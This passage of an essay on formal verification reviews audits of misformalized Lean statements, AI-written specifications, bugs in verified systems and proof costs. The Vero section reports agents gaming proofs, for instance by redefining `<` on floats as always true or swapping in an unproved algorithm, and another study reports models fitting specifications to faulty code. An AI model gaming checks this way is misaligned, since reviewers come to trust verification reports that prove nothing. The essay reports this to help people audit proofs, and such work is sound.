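Experts have put much effort into making the arguments readable. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams to lead the work of understanding, verifying and publishing its refutation, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. They also planned to produce a proof that people can read in full, and to hold review meetings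 online by the end of the year and in person in 2027. In late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another, simpler refutation.

By then, reactions to huge Lean proofs had become almost routine. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) announced the proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day he heard about it, and expressed little doubt there beyond the word "apparently" in the title.

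Blog posts by a few prominent computer scientists are a poor guide to what most mathematicians think, and a worse one to how people would treat a proof about ordinary software. A famous theorem attracts experts who examine its statement, write simpler proofs and look for mistakes. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that proofs about programs get no such attention. Nobody is likely to publish a simpler proof about a payroll system, for example, so the reviewer who approves the system's specification may be the only person with a chance to notice an error in it.

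### Belief without understanding

On September 11, 2026, a few weeks before the Unique Games proof appeared, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

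A very small Lean proof shows how belief and understanding can come apart:

```lean
example : ∀ a b : Fin 5, a * b = b * a := by decide
```

`Fin 5` contains the numbers 0 to 4, with arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 4. The statement is that the order of multiplication doesn't matter for these numbers. The tactic `decide` proves it by checking all 25 cases. Nobody who sees Lean accept the proof has any reason to doubt the statement, but the proof doesn't explain *why* it is true or show whether it would still be true with 6 numbers or 600.

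A different argument represents a × b as dots in a rows of b. Turning the picture on its side gives b rows of a, with the same number of dots. This explains the result and works for all whole numbers, so it also covers `Fin 600`. The argument is easy to remember and reuse. A mathematician quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly describes understanding as making something "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea.

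To believe a machine-checked theorem, readers have to trust the checker and read the statement correctly, but they can do both without learning the idea behind the proof. In traditional review, mathematicians had to follow a proof to check it, so they learned the idea as they became convinced. The reviewer who found the gap in Wiles's proof must have understood that part well enough to ask the right question. Now people can accept a theorem first and look for the idea afterwards, as Moshkovitz and O'Donnell did, or never look for it.

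The Fields medallists' complaint applies less strongly to software, because people usually want a program for what it does. A reviewer deciding whether a sorting function is safe to use doesn't need to understand the idea behind its proof, as long as the theorem covers everything that matters. But reviewers also care about what happens after they approve the code. Some respondents in the Saskatchewan survey, for example, missed having an accountable author who could explain and maintain it. When the requirements change, the old proof shows only that the program met the previous ones, and somebody has to write a new specification and work out which parts of the program to change.

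## Audits of proofs that proved the wrong statement

In recent audits, about 5% to 50% of the formal statements failed to express what people intended, depending on the audit. The audits differ too much in subject and method to show whether people or AI systems make more mistakes, but they do show that misformalization is common, even in collections that experts built with care.

### Statements that people wrote

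*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* describes how mathematicians spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed each translation for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for errors they had missed. The models found mistakes in the formalizations for 11 of the 50 papers (22%).

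For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. One theorem's upper bound on a positive number is a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because the logarithm is 0. Experts would assume that ℓ is at least 2, but a literal translation into Lean would be impossible to prove.

The team fixed all of these problems before releasing the statements, and nobody has found another since. By October 2, 2026, outsiders had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs show that the 40 are true, but a true statement can still differ from the theorem in the paper. The 22% may be low for research mathematics in general, because the team mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean.

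The same paper gives figures for Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems. It held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes to misformalizations, about one fix for every seven statements. This ratio isn't an error rate, since one statement may need several fixes and others may contain unnoticed mistakes. The figures also don't separate human-written statements from AI-written ones.

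Program specifications did worse in an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written reference specification in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit the benchmark and flagged 81 of the problems. The reference specification was flawed in 80 of them, about half the benchmark, and a helper function was at fault in the other. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

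The flaws had very different consequences for anyone who tried to prove a program correct:

| Flaw in the specification | Programs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Shifts letters in the wrong direction | One that decrypts instead of encrypting |
| Picks the smallest prime instead of the largest | One that makes the same mistake |
| Gives a condition for "YES" in one direction only | One that always answers "YES" |
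| Demands that an input be positive, when it may be 0 | None |
| Requires a list's length to equal a number that may be negative | None |

The last two flaws would show up as soon as somebody attempted a proof, but the first three would not, because an agent can still write a program that meets the specification. Sosso and colleagues gave three AI agents the reference specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 proved its program correct on 34 of the 81 flawed problems, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi K2.5 on 24.

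The agents could see the specification while writing the program, so they could fit the program to it. They succeeded most often when the flaw made the specification weaker. Claude completed proofs for 13 of the 17 problems with such flaws, compared with 21 of the other 64. This comparison is rough because Sosso and colleagues inferred from each flaw's type whether it weakened the specification, without checking individual cases.

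### A missing pair of brackets

One CLEVER problem asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Because of missing brackets, its specification puts no constraint on the area unless a is zero. In simplified form, a specification with this fault could be:

```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result = a * h)
```

The arrow means "if … then", and the last equation says that twice the area equals the base times the height. The intention is to give one rule for a = 0 and another for every other a. But `∧` binds more tightly than `→` in Lean, much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition in arithmetic. The line therefore means:

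```lean
a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result = a * h))
```

Everything after the first arrow now applies only when a is zero. For a triangle with base 4 and height 3, `a = 0` is false, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The specification therefore accepts 5 and −100 as well as the correct area, 6.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification for every triangle. The proof takes two lines:

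```lean
example (a h : Rat) :
    a = 0 → (0 : Rat) = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * 0 = a * h) := by
  intro ha
  exact ⟨rfl, fun hne => absurd ha hne⟩
```

`Rat` is Lean's type for fractions. The line with `intro` assumes that a is zero. The last line then proves both halves of the conclusion, that 0 equals itself and that a can't be both zero and not zero. The proof needs no geometry because the area formula never applies.

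Brackets around the first rule would repair the specification. A better repair is to replace the two cases with `2 * result = a * h`, which already forces the result to be 0 when a is 0.

Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 had faults like this one, in which the author misjudged how Lean interprets a formula. Subtraction is another common example. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that is right on paper can be wrong in Lean. In 21 specifications, the author had misread the problem or formalized the wrong operation.

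### Specifications that AI systems wrote

The CLEVER audit also gives a rare comparison between people and AI on the same problems. With minimal instructions, Claude wrote specifications that were judged reasonable readings of the description for 147 of the 161 problems, and with added guidelines, for 157. But Claude itself made those judgments. The researchers inspected them and found no evident errors, but nobody outside the project reviewed them, whereas the CLEVER team reviewed the judgments of the human-written specifications.

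When Claude made mistakes, it mostly left out or misstated requirements, and it seldom got Lean's notation wrong. Reviewers of AI-written specifications should therefore probably spend more time looking for omissions than for notation errors.

*AuXSpec* checks AI-written specifications more independently and shows what reviewing and proving each find. For each programming problem, AI models wrote the postcondition in two forms. One is a mathematical statement, such as "there is a whole number n for which the sum equals n × k". A computer can't try every whole number, so the other is a check it can run, such as whether k divides the sum. The models' work had to pass test cases and a review by AI judges. Agents then tried to prove that the two forms agree on all valid inputs.

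A researcher also reviewed 300 of the problems. Together, the review and the proof attempts revealed specification errors in 14 of them, about 5%. The review alone identified nine of the 14, the proof attempts alone identified two, and both identified the other three.

In the nine cases that only the researcher found, the proof correctly established that the two forms of the postcondition agreed. They agreed because both contained the same mistake. A proof relates one formal text to another, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding that both contain.

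The two errors that only a proof attempt found were invisible to a careful reader for a different reason. One was another bracket problem, in a postcondition of this form:

```lean
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

A reader would probably read this as saying that, for every position i below n, A holds exactly when B does. But Lean groups it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. For positions at or beyond n, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the formula holds there only if B is also true. No output could satisfy that postcondition. The researcher had read the line and approved it, but an attempt to prove it equivalent to the runnable version was bound to fail. In the other case, the runnable version compared distances using floating-point arithmetic, about which Lean can prove very little.

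Proof attempts exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, or 1%. The researcher found nine more errors among the 300 reviewed problems, or 3%. If the 2,737 unreviewed problems have such errors at the same rate, roughly 80 of them have a wrong specification and a valid proof that its two forms agree.

### Specifications for real software

Agents do much worse at turning bug reports into specifications than they do with textbook problems, which have shorter and more complete descriptions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified and asked for a formal specification of each fix in three verification tools, Lean, Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Nagini (which verifies Python). Three AI auditors then tried to find faults in each specification, and a majority had to approve it.

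| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit (%) | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Left out part of what the issue requires (%) | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Ruled out correct behaviour (%) | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Let a wrong program pass (%) | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

On average, 56% passed. By far the most common fault was specifying too few functions. Suppose a program saves dates incorrectly, and fixing it requires changing both the function that writes them and the one that reads them. An agent might specify the writing function perfectly and prove its new code correct, but users would still get the wrong dates back because the agent didn't specify the reading function.

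The figures depend on the judgment of AI auditors, who may be too strict or too lenient. But their verdicts correlated with whether the code worked, even though they never saw the code or the test results. They rejected 92% of the specifications from attempts whose code failed the benchmark's hidden tests, and 51% of those from attempts whose code passed. Harder issues could also explain part of this gap, by making both the code and the specification worse. Even when an agent fixes the bug, its specification is about as likely as not to be inadequate.

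Requiring Claude to write a specification and prove that its code met it barely changed how often it solved the problem. Claude passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems without a specification, and on 83.8% to 85.6% with its own. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the rate rose to 94.0% to 96.2%. This is limited evidence for formal methods, because the supplied specifications came from an agent that had seen the correct fix, and a structured English description with no formal logic raised the rate further, to 97.8%.

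Ma and colleagues argue that the formality of a specification matters when patches are checked more strictly. When an AI auditor searched for inputs on which Claude's unaided patches behaved differently from the official fix, the share of problems solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test failed the audit. With the English description, the rate under the same audit was 80.0%. With a formal specification, it stayed around 94%, but for those patches the researchers instead checked whether the code verified against the specification and matched the submitted patch. A patch could pass that check and still differ from the official fix in ways the specification doesn't cover. A fair comparison would require running the auditor's search on the patches written with a formal specification too.

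### When the program is wrong

A reviewer wants a specification most when the program may contain a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this case with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people wrote for programming contests. They gave three models the problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

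A faithful specification should make the proof fail if the program is incorrect. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that the researchers classified as faithful. They classified specifications by running test cases against them, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150. Many of the remaining specifications had syntax errors or were too complicated to classify.

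How often Frama-C accepted an incorrect program matters more to a reviewer. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of accepted programs that would be wrong if half of all programs were correct.

| Model | Correct programs accepted (%) | Incorrect programs accepted (%) | Accepted programs that would be wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 13 |
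| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6 | 7.6 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6 | 9.2 | 39 |

With GPT-5.5's specifications, about one in eight verified programs would be wrong. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current agents should do better.

Some of the specifications behind these false acceptances were weak. More often, the model had specified what the faulty code did instead of what the description required. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency in machine-written tests.

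This can easily happen, as it did with a correct program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The figure starts as a single cell and grows by one layer at a time, giving 1, 5, 13 and so on, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which Frama-C proved immediately. Given the task description as well, it specified how each layer adds cells to the previous figure. That specification is closer to the task and would expose a wrong formula, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the layers add up to 2n(n − 1) + 1.

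The first specification, which merely repeats the code, would score better on a count of successful proofs. Across all three models, specifications for correct programs verified 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the description.

Feedback from the verifier can make specifications less faithful. Wang and colleagues let models revise their specifications over several rounds, with another model judging when to stop. The overall share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then declined, perhaps because it adjusted its specifications to fit the faulty code.

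### Agents that change what a statement means

A specification can also be correct while the proof establishes something else. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications that AI systems drafted or translated and people reviewed. Agents then had to write the code and prove that it met the specifications. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects.

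The researchers caught agents using several tricks that leave the text of a specification untouched. One is to redefine a symbol:

```lean
instance (priority := 2000) : LT Float := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This line makes `x < y` true for any two floating-point numbers, and its high priority makes Lean use it instead of the normal definition. A specification requiring a list of prices to be in increasing order would then hold for every list.

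A subtler trick appeared in a project about shortest paths. The agent defined its function as whatever number satisfies the specification. This made the proof trivial, but no computer can run such a definition. The agent therefore used a Lean feature to attach an ordinary path-finding algorithm that would run in its place, and the proof did not cover that algorithm. The algorithm's output matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated graphs, so it may well have been correct, but those tests were the only real evidence. The project's grader now rejects any submission that uses this feature.

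Agents also exploited gaps in the specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. Ye and colleagues found that these replacements behaved correctly but were less efficient. The proofs were valid because the specifications had no requirements for speed.

### Checking the specification itself

The easiest check, which Lahiri describes, is to test the specification with right and wrong answers before anyone attempts a proof. For the triangle with base 4 and height 3, testing the wrong answer 5 would reveal the flaw.

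Testing a specification catches only some of its errors. An earlier team used property-based testing on CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 problems, while Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed specifications. In *AuXSpec*, every specification later found to be wrong, whether by people or through proof attempts, had already passed tests with both right and wrong answers. Tests are more useful as a training signal. The AuXSpec team trained a model with rewards based on tests and AI judges, and the share of its specifications that met the team's criteria on the first attempt rose from 19% to 66%.

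Two reviewers then examined 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and found errors in ten. All ten errors were in the precondition, the part that defines which inputs are valid, and each allowed some inputs that the problem excludes. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless because a proof that covers too many inputs still covers all the valid ones, although the extra inputs may make the proof harder or impossible to complete.

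Writing a second specification independently and trying to prove it equivalent to the original catches more flawed specifications than trying to prove a program correct. On CLEVER, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the reference specification as the problem in 72 of the 81 flawed problems when it compared the reference with its own specifications, but in only 41 when it tried to prove a program correct. It also wrongly called the reference flawed in eight of the 80 sound problems, mostly where the description allowed more than one reading.

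The comparison fails if both specifications contain the same error, which happened three times in Sosso and colleagues' experiments. It can also fail if no program can satisfy either one. Under CLEVER's test, two specifications are equivalent if the same programs satisfy both, so two impossible specifications count as equivalent.

Another approach is to ask a model for a wrong program that still verifies. For the triangle, it could offer a program that always returns 0, and a reviewer would see the problem at once. Ma and colleagues used this method when they built their reference specifications. They also required the original buggy code to fail verification, and made small changes to the correct code to see whether the verifier would reject them.

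In an audit of specifications that Claude had written for itself, searching for wrong versions of the specified functions exposed a fault in only about 4%, but 42% left out part of the required behaviour. Such a search doesn't reveal that another function should have been specified too, so somebody has to compare the specification with the original request as a whole.

In Vero, an agent that suspects that a specification is impossible to satisfy can submit a proof that it is. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, although Ye and colleagues don't give a total. The method can't detect a specification that is too weak, since a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

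Asking a capable model to audit the statement has worked well, and found 11 errors in the Annals set. The instructions encouraged the models to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof, which would suggest that the statement was wrong. The AI judges in AuXSpec were much less effective. They rejected under 4% of the postconditions that reached them and missed all the errors that people and proof attempts found later. They ran on a smaller model and only read the text, which may explain the difference.

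Finally, a model can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language for a person to compare with the original request. The students in the *LeanSide* experiment noticed 83% of the changed meanings this way, though having written the original steps gave them an advantage.

The translation also has to be literal. A literal version of the triangle specification would be "if the base is zero, then the area is zero and, if the base is not zero, twice the area is the base times the height". The contradiction between "is zero" and "is not zero" reveals the mistake. A model that guesses what the author meant might write "the area is half the base times the height", and the reviewer would approve a specification that means something else. One precaution is to use a model that hasn't seen the original request, so that it has less to guess from.

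## Defects found in verified software in use

In each of three published searches, people found bugs in software with machine-checked proofs but placed none of them in the proved part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested 11 compilers, one of which, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes a search of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura had presented as a success.

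| Where the bug was | Three distributed systems | CompCert | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or model of the machine | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unverified surrounding code | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Verification tools or language runtime | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Proved part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes in CompCert, but they don't report which part was at fault.

The zeros in the last row partly result from how people classify failures. When a validly proved program fails, they attribute the failure to something the proof assumed or left out. Comparing proved code with unproved code that does the same job is more informative, and the studies of distributed systems and compilers both allow this.

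### Servers with proved protocols

The three distributed systems were IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Coq. Their proofs mainly concern protocols, the rules by which several servers keep their data consistent. Protocols are hard to get right because any server may crash or fall behind. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs during a search that lasted more than eight months, and found none.

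Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Eight of these were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had none. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between those two steps lost the data. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's data contained any, so a client could slip extra commands into a single request.

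One of Verdi's eight defects could arguably go in the last row of the table. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while listing the requests the first had missed. The function that crashed came from verified Coq code, which a tool had translated into OCaml. The function called itself once for each missing request until it ran out of memory for unfinished calls. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the environment because the proof didn't cover memory use, but a user would probably say that the verified code had crashed.

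IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. If the network duplicated a message asking the server to add 1 to a counter, the counter could go up by 2. The real code prevented this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, the program still passed verification. The developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour left the application to handle duplicates. Chapar's specification bug was an assertion in an example program that repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail, like the tautological tests that code reviewers complain about.

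The bugs in the verification tools were the most alarming for anyone who relies on a reported pass. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in Dafny's output, which gave the number of errors. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny reported the crash in a second message, so the build tool missed it and reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained a false assertion. This happened in practice, because the copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries and crashed on starting. Dafny also reported success if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS.

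These faults were in scripts and error handling, not in the parts that reason about proofs, which the study wasn't designed to examine. Other people have since found bugs there too. Besides the flaw Kumar found in Lean's kernel, a July release note from Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a similar one. Even so, according to the newsletter Computer Things, verified code goes wrong much less often because of a faulty prover than for any other reason.

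For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems. They counted 555 serious bugs, including 12 in protocols, with at least one protocol bug in each system. This supports the view that the proofs prevented protocol bugs in the verified systems. But protocols accounted for only 2% of the reported bugs, while management tools and data storage accounted for 70%. Proving only the protocol correct would therefore remove some severe bugs but leave nearly all the others.

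### The part of CompCert that nobody could break

A compiler's correctness proof should guarantee that the machine code behaves like the original program. Yang and colleagues tested compilers for this with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs.

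CompCert mistranslated this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The C compiler CompCert, in its version for PowerPC processors, miscompiled a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to `1 && x`. That expression is 1 if `x` is not zero and 0 otherwise, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. CompCert had evidently compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the verified stages. The proof guaranteed only that those later stages would faithfully translate what the front end gave them, even if it was already wrong. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of the reports of these bugs.

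Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. Some instructions have only 16 bits for a number, but the model didn't include that limit, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers that were too large. These bugs did little harm because the assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instructions.

Apart from CompCert, every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested had bugs in its middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle end is verified, and they found no such bugs in it after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong translations.

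I think this result is the strongest evidence in the defect records that proofs work, because the other compilers provide a comparison and Csmith was designed to find middle-end bugs. But Csmith's programs didn't use floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the result is little evidence of how CompCert handles those.

### Proofs and random tests on the same system

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing access rules, such as which users may edit a shared list. Its developers used both proofs and random tests, and *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists the bugs that each method found.

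The team wrote Cedar's main components twice. One version is a short model in Lean, and the team proved theorems about it, for instance that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it. The other is the fast version that customers run, which is written in the programming language Rust and has no proof. Every day, the team runs both versions on millions of random rules and requests and compares the results. It also runs property-based tests on the Rust code, including parts that have no Lean model.

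| Method | Bugs found | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting proofs about the Lean model | 4 | All in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before use |
| Comparing the Rust version with the Lean model | 10 | Differences in details, such as how to measure the length of a text |
| Property-based tests | 11 | Six in the parser, two in the formatter, three in the validator |

One of the four bugs found through proofs could make the validator run forever. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes on every input, and the team noticed the problem while writing that proof. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

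The tests found bugs that these proofs could not have revealed. The parser, which reads the text of a rule, has no Lean model, so no theorem covered it. A theorem about the Lean model also cannot expose a mistake in the Rust code. In one case, comparing the two showed that the model was wrong, because it rejected `::`, a valid internet address. None of the proved properties covered how the model reads addresses.

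Testing found 21 bugs and the proofs found four, but these counts are a poor measure of the methods' relative effectiveness. The tests covered nearly 16,000 lines of Rust, while the Lean model has fewer than 1,700 lines. The order of work also affected the counts. Property-based tests found three violations of a rule about the validator before the team had finished proving that rule for the model. The proof might have exposed some of them if it had come first.

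Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never or rarely produced. Three involved malformed rules or data descriptions, which the generators didn't systematically create, and three were in functions that the tests didn't call. The endless loop is one of the nine. Most of the others were in the parsers or in Rust functions with no Lean counterpart, so a proof about the model wouldn't have caught them either.

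### A malicious file and the lean-zip theorem

In the experiment described in the April 2026 post, a Claude agent attacked a copy of lean-zip from which the theorems and documentation had been removed, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Over roughly 19 hours, the agent ran the program on about 105.8 million generated inputs.

It found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, but a malicious file can list any size. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files, which tried to allocate the listed amount of memory without checking it. If the listed size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and stopped.

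The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read an enormous amount of data into them, which can overwrite other parts of memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending.

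Neither bug contradicts the theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem is about two functions working on data already in memory, and both bugs occur earlier, while the program is reading the file. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker could create a file another way. A customer who hears that lean-zip is verified could easily assume that it opens files safely. Three people in the password manager pilot similarly thought the green icon applied to the whole product.

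A June presentation from Lean (2026) contains a later version of the theorem, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the guarantee holds for data up to that size. Such a limit could stop a tiny file from expanding until it fills the memory, but a function that ignored the limit would still satisfy the theorem.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which the post describes as the more remarkable result. The absence of errors is probably due in part to Lean itself, which normally prevents a program from reading past the end of an array, whether or not anyone has proved what the program computes. An unverified Lean program might therefore have done equally well in this test.

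### Claude's formalization of the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude worked in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which the result depends on which task runs first. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss the case in *The proof is in the spec*, published on the website of their company, Runtime Verification.

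They accept that the bugs were real and call the method excellent for finding more, because formalizing a program forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. But they argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. If Claude reads a program in one language and describes it in Lean, the proofs are about Claude's description, which may leave out an error case that the real program must handle. The theorem may also fail to express what people wanted, as audits of benchmarks have often found.

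One example of a description that doesn't match the program comes from the benchmark SysMoBench. When asked for a TLA+ description of how the program etcd implements the Raft protocol, Claude returned essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

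Runtime Verification has a commercial interest in this argument. Its page *Assurance work by formal methods experts* offers audits, formal proofs and fuzzing campaigns, so the company benefits if readers decide that AI-written proofs need expert supervision. The argument is still sound. Cedar's developers wrote a model and a program to match each other, and random testing still found ten differences between them. Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same kind of comparison as a check that takes little effort, or better, using a fixed translation program instead of a language model. Category Labs, a blockchain company that verifies its own software, also warns that a proof can miss bugs when the code differs from the proved model.

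Developers can check the 16 bugs without trusting any proof, just as they can check the failing inputs from property-based tests. It is unclear how much the formalization helped, since Claude might have found many of the same bugs in an ordinary code review. In one case, however, Category Labs reports that a proof about its C++ code exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports bugs that went undetected for years until Claude tried to prove the code secure.

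### What to test after a proof

These records cover too few systems to give a defect rate for verified software. Three of the systems were research prototypes, and the CompCert results are 15 years old. People are also more likely to publish a bug in "proved" software than a search that found nothing, because the bug is more surprising. Companies that describe their own verification work have the opposite incentive, to report few defects. Neither tendency easily explains why the searches found so little wrong with proved code, because a proved function that violated its theorem would have been even more surprising, and so more likely to be published.

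The locations of these bugs are a reasonable guide to what users should test. Code that reads untrusted input comes first, unless a theorem covers *all* input, not just input the program itself produced. A tester should send malformed and malicious files through the complete program, as the agent did with lean-zip. Programs that store data or use a network also need tests in which the power fails halfway through a write, or a message arrives twice or never.

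If a proof is about a model, developers need to regularly compare the production code with that model on random inputs, including malformed ones. Cedar's team also saves inputs from its random tests and reruns them whenever the code changes, which has caught bugs in new features before release.

Verification also needs testing. Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving the tools a false statement to see whether they reject it, which would have immediately exposed the defect in IronFleet's build tool. They also broke programs on purpose to see whether verification failed, as Ma and colleagues did when they built their reference specifications.

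Fonseca and colleagues combined such checks in a toolkit that detects 13 of their 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so this figure probably overstates how well it would detect others. To save effort, the toolkit doesn't test the verified code, and one of the three bugs it misses is the crash in the function translated from Coq. Users should therefore also test the proved part with far more data than they expect it to handle, and check how much time and memory it uses.

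## What a proof costs compared with tests

For most of its history, formal verification took far too much work for ordinary software. The operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code and 435 lines of verified C per person-year. The proofs of the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

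Proofs had started to take less work before language models wrote them. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a cryptographic library with 41,000 lines of verified C and assembly code. It took roughly three person-years, with about 30 times as many lines verified per person-year as for seL4. The comparison somewhat favors EverCrypt, because seL4 is a kernel and has more parts that interact.

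Tests have become cheaper too. Maaz and colleagues estimated that an AI agent can find a valid bug in a Python package for about ten dollars. So a proof now has to be compared with machine-written tests, which cost much less than handwritten ones.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest project of this kind so far. They started from fuzz tests that already existed in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. For a fuzz test, a programmer writes a short function that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. For an imaginary library that reads documents, it could be:

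```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

`data` points to the bytes and `size` is the number of bytes. A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. The oracle is that the program must not crash, so nobody has to work out the correct output.

To turn the test into a theorem, the same requirement has to hold for every input instead of the ones that the fuzzer happens to try. In simplified form:

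∀ data: size(data) < 64 MB → run(program, data) ends in a normal exit

In this formula, "program" is the compiled machine code and "run" is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A normal exit is one without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

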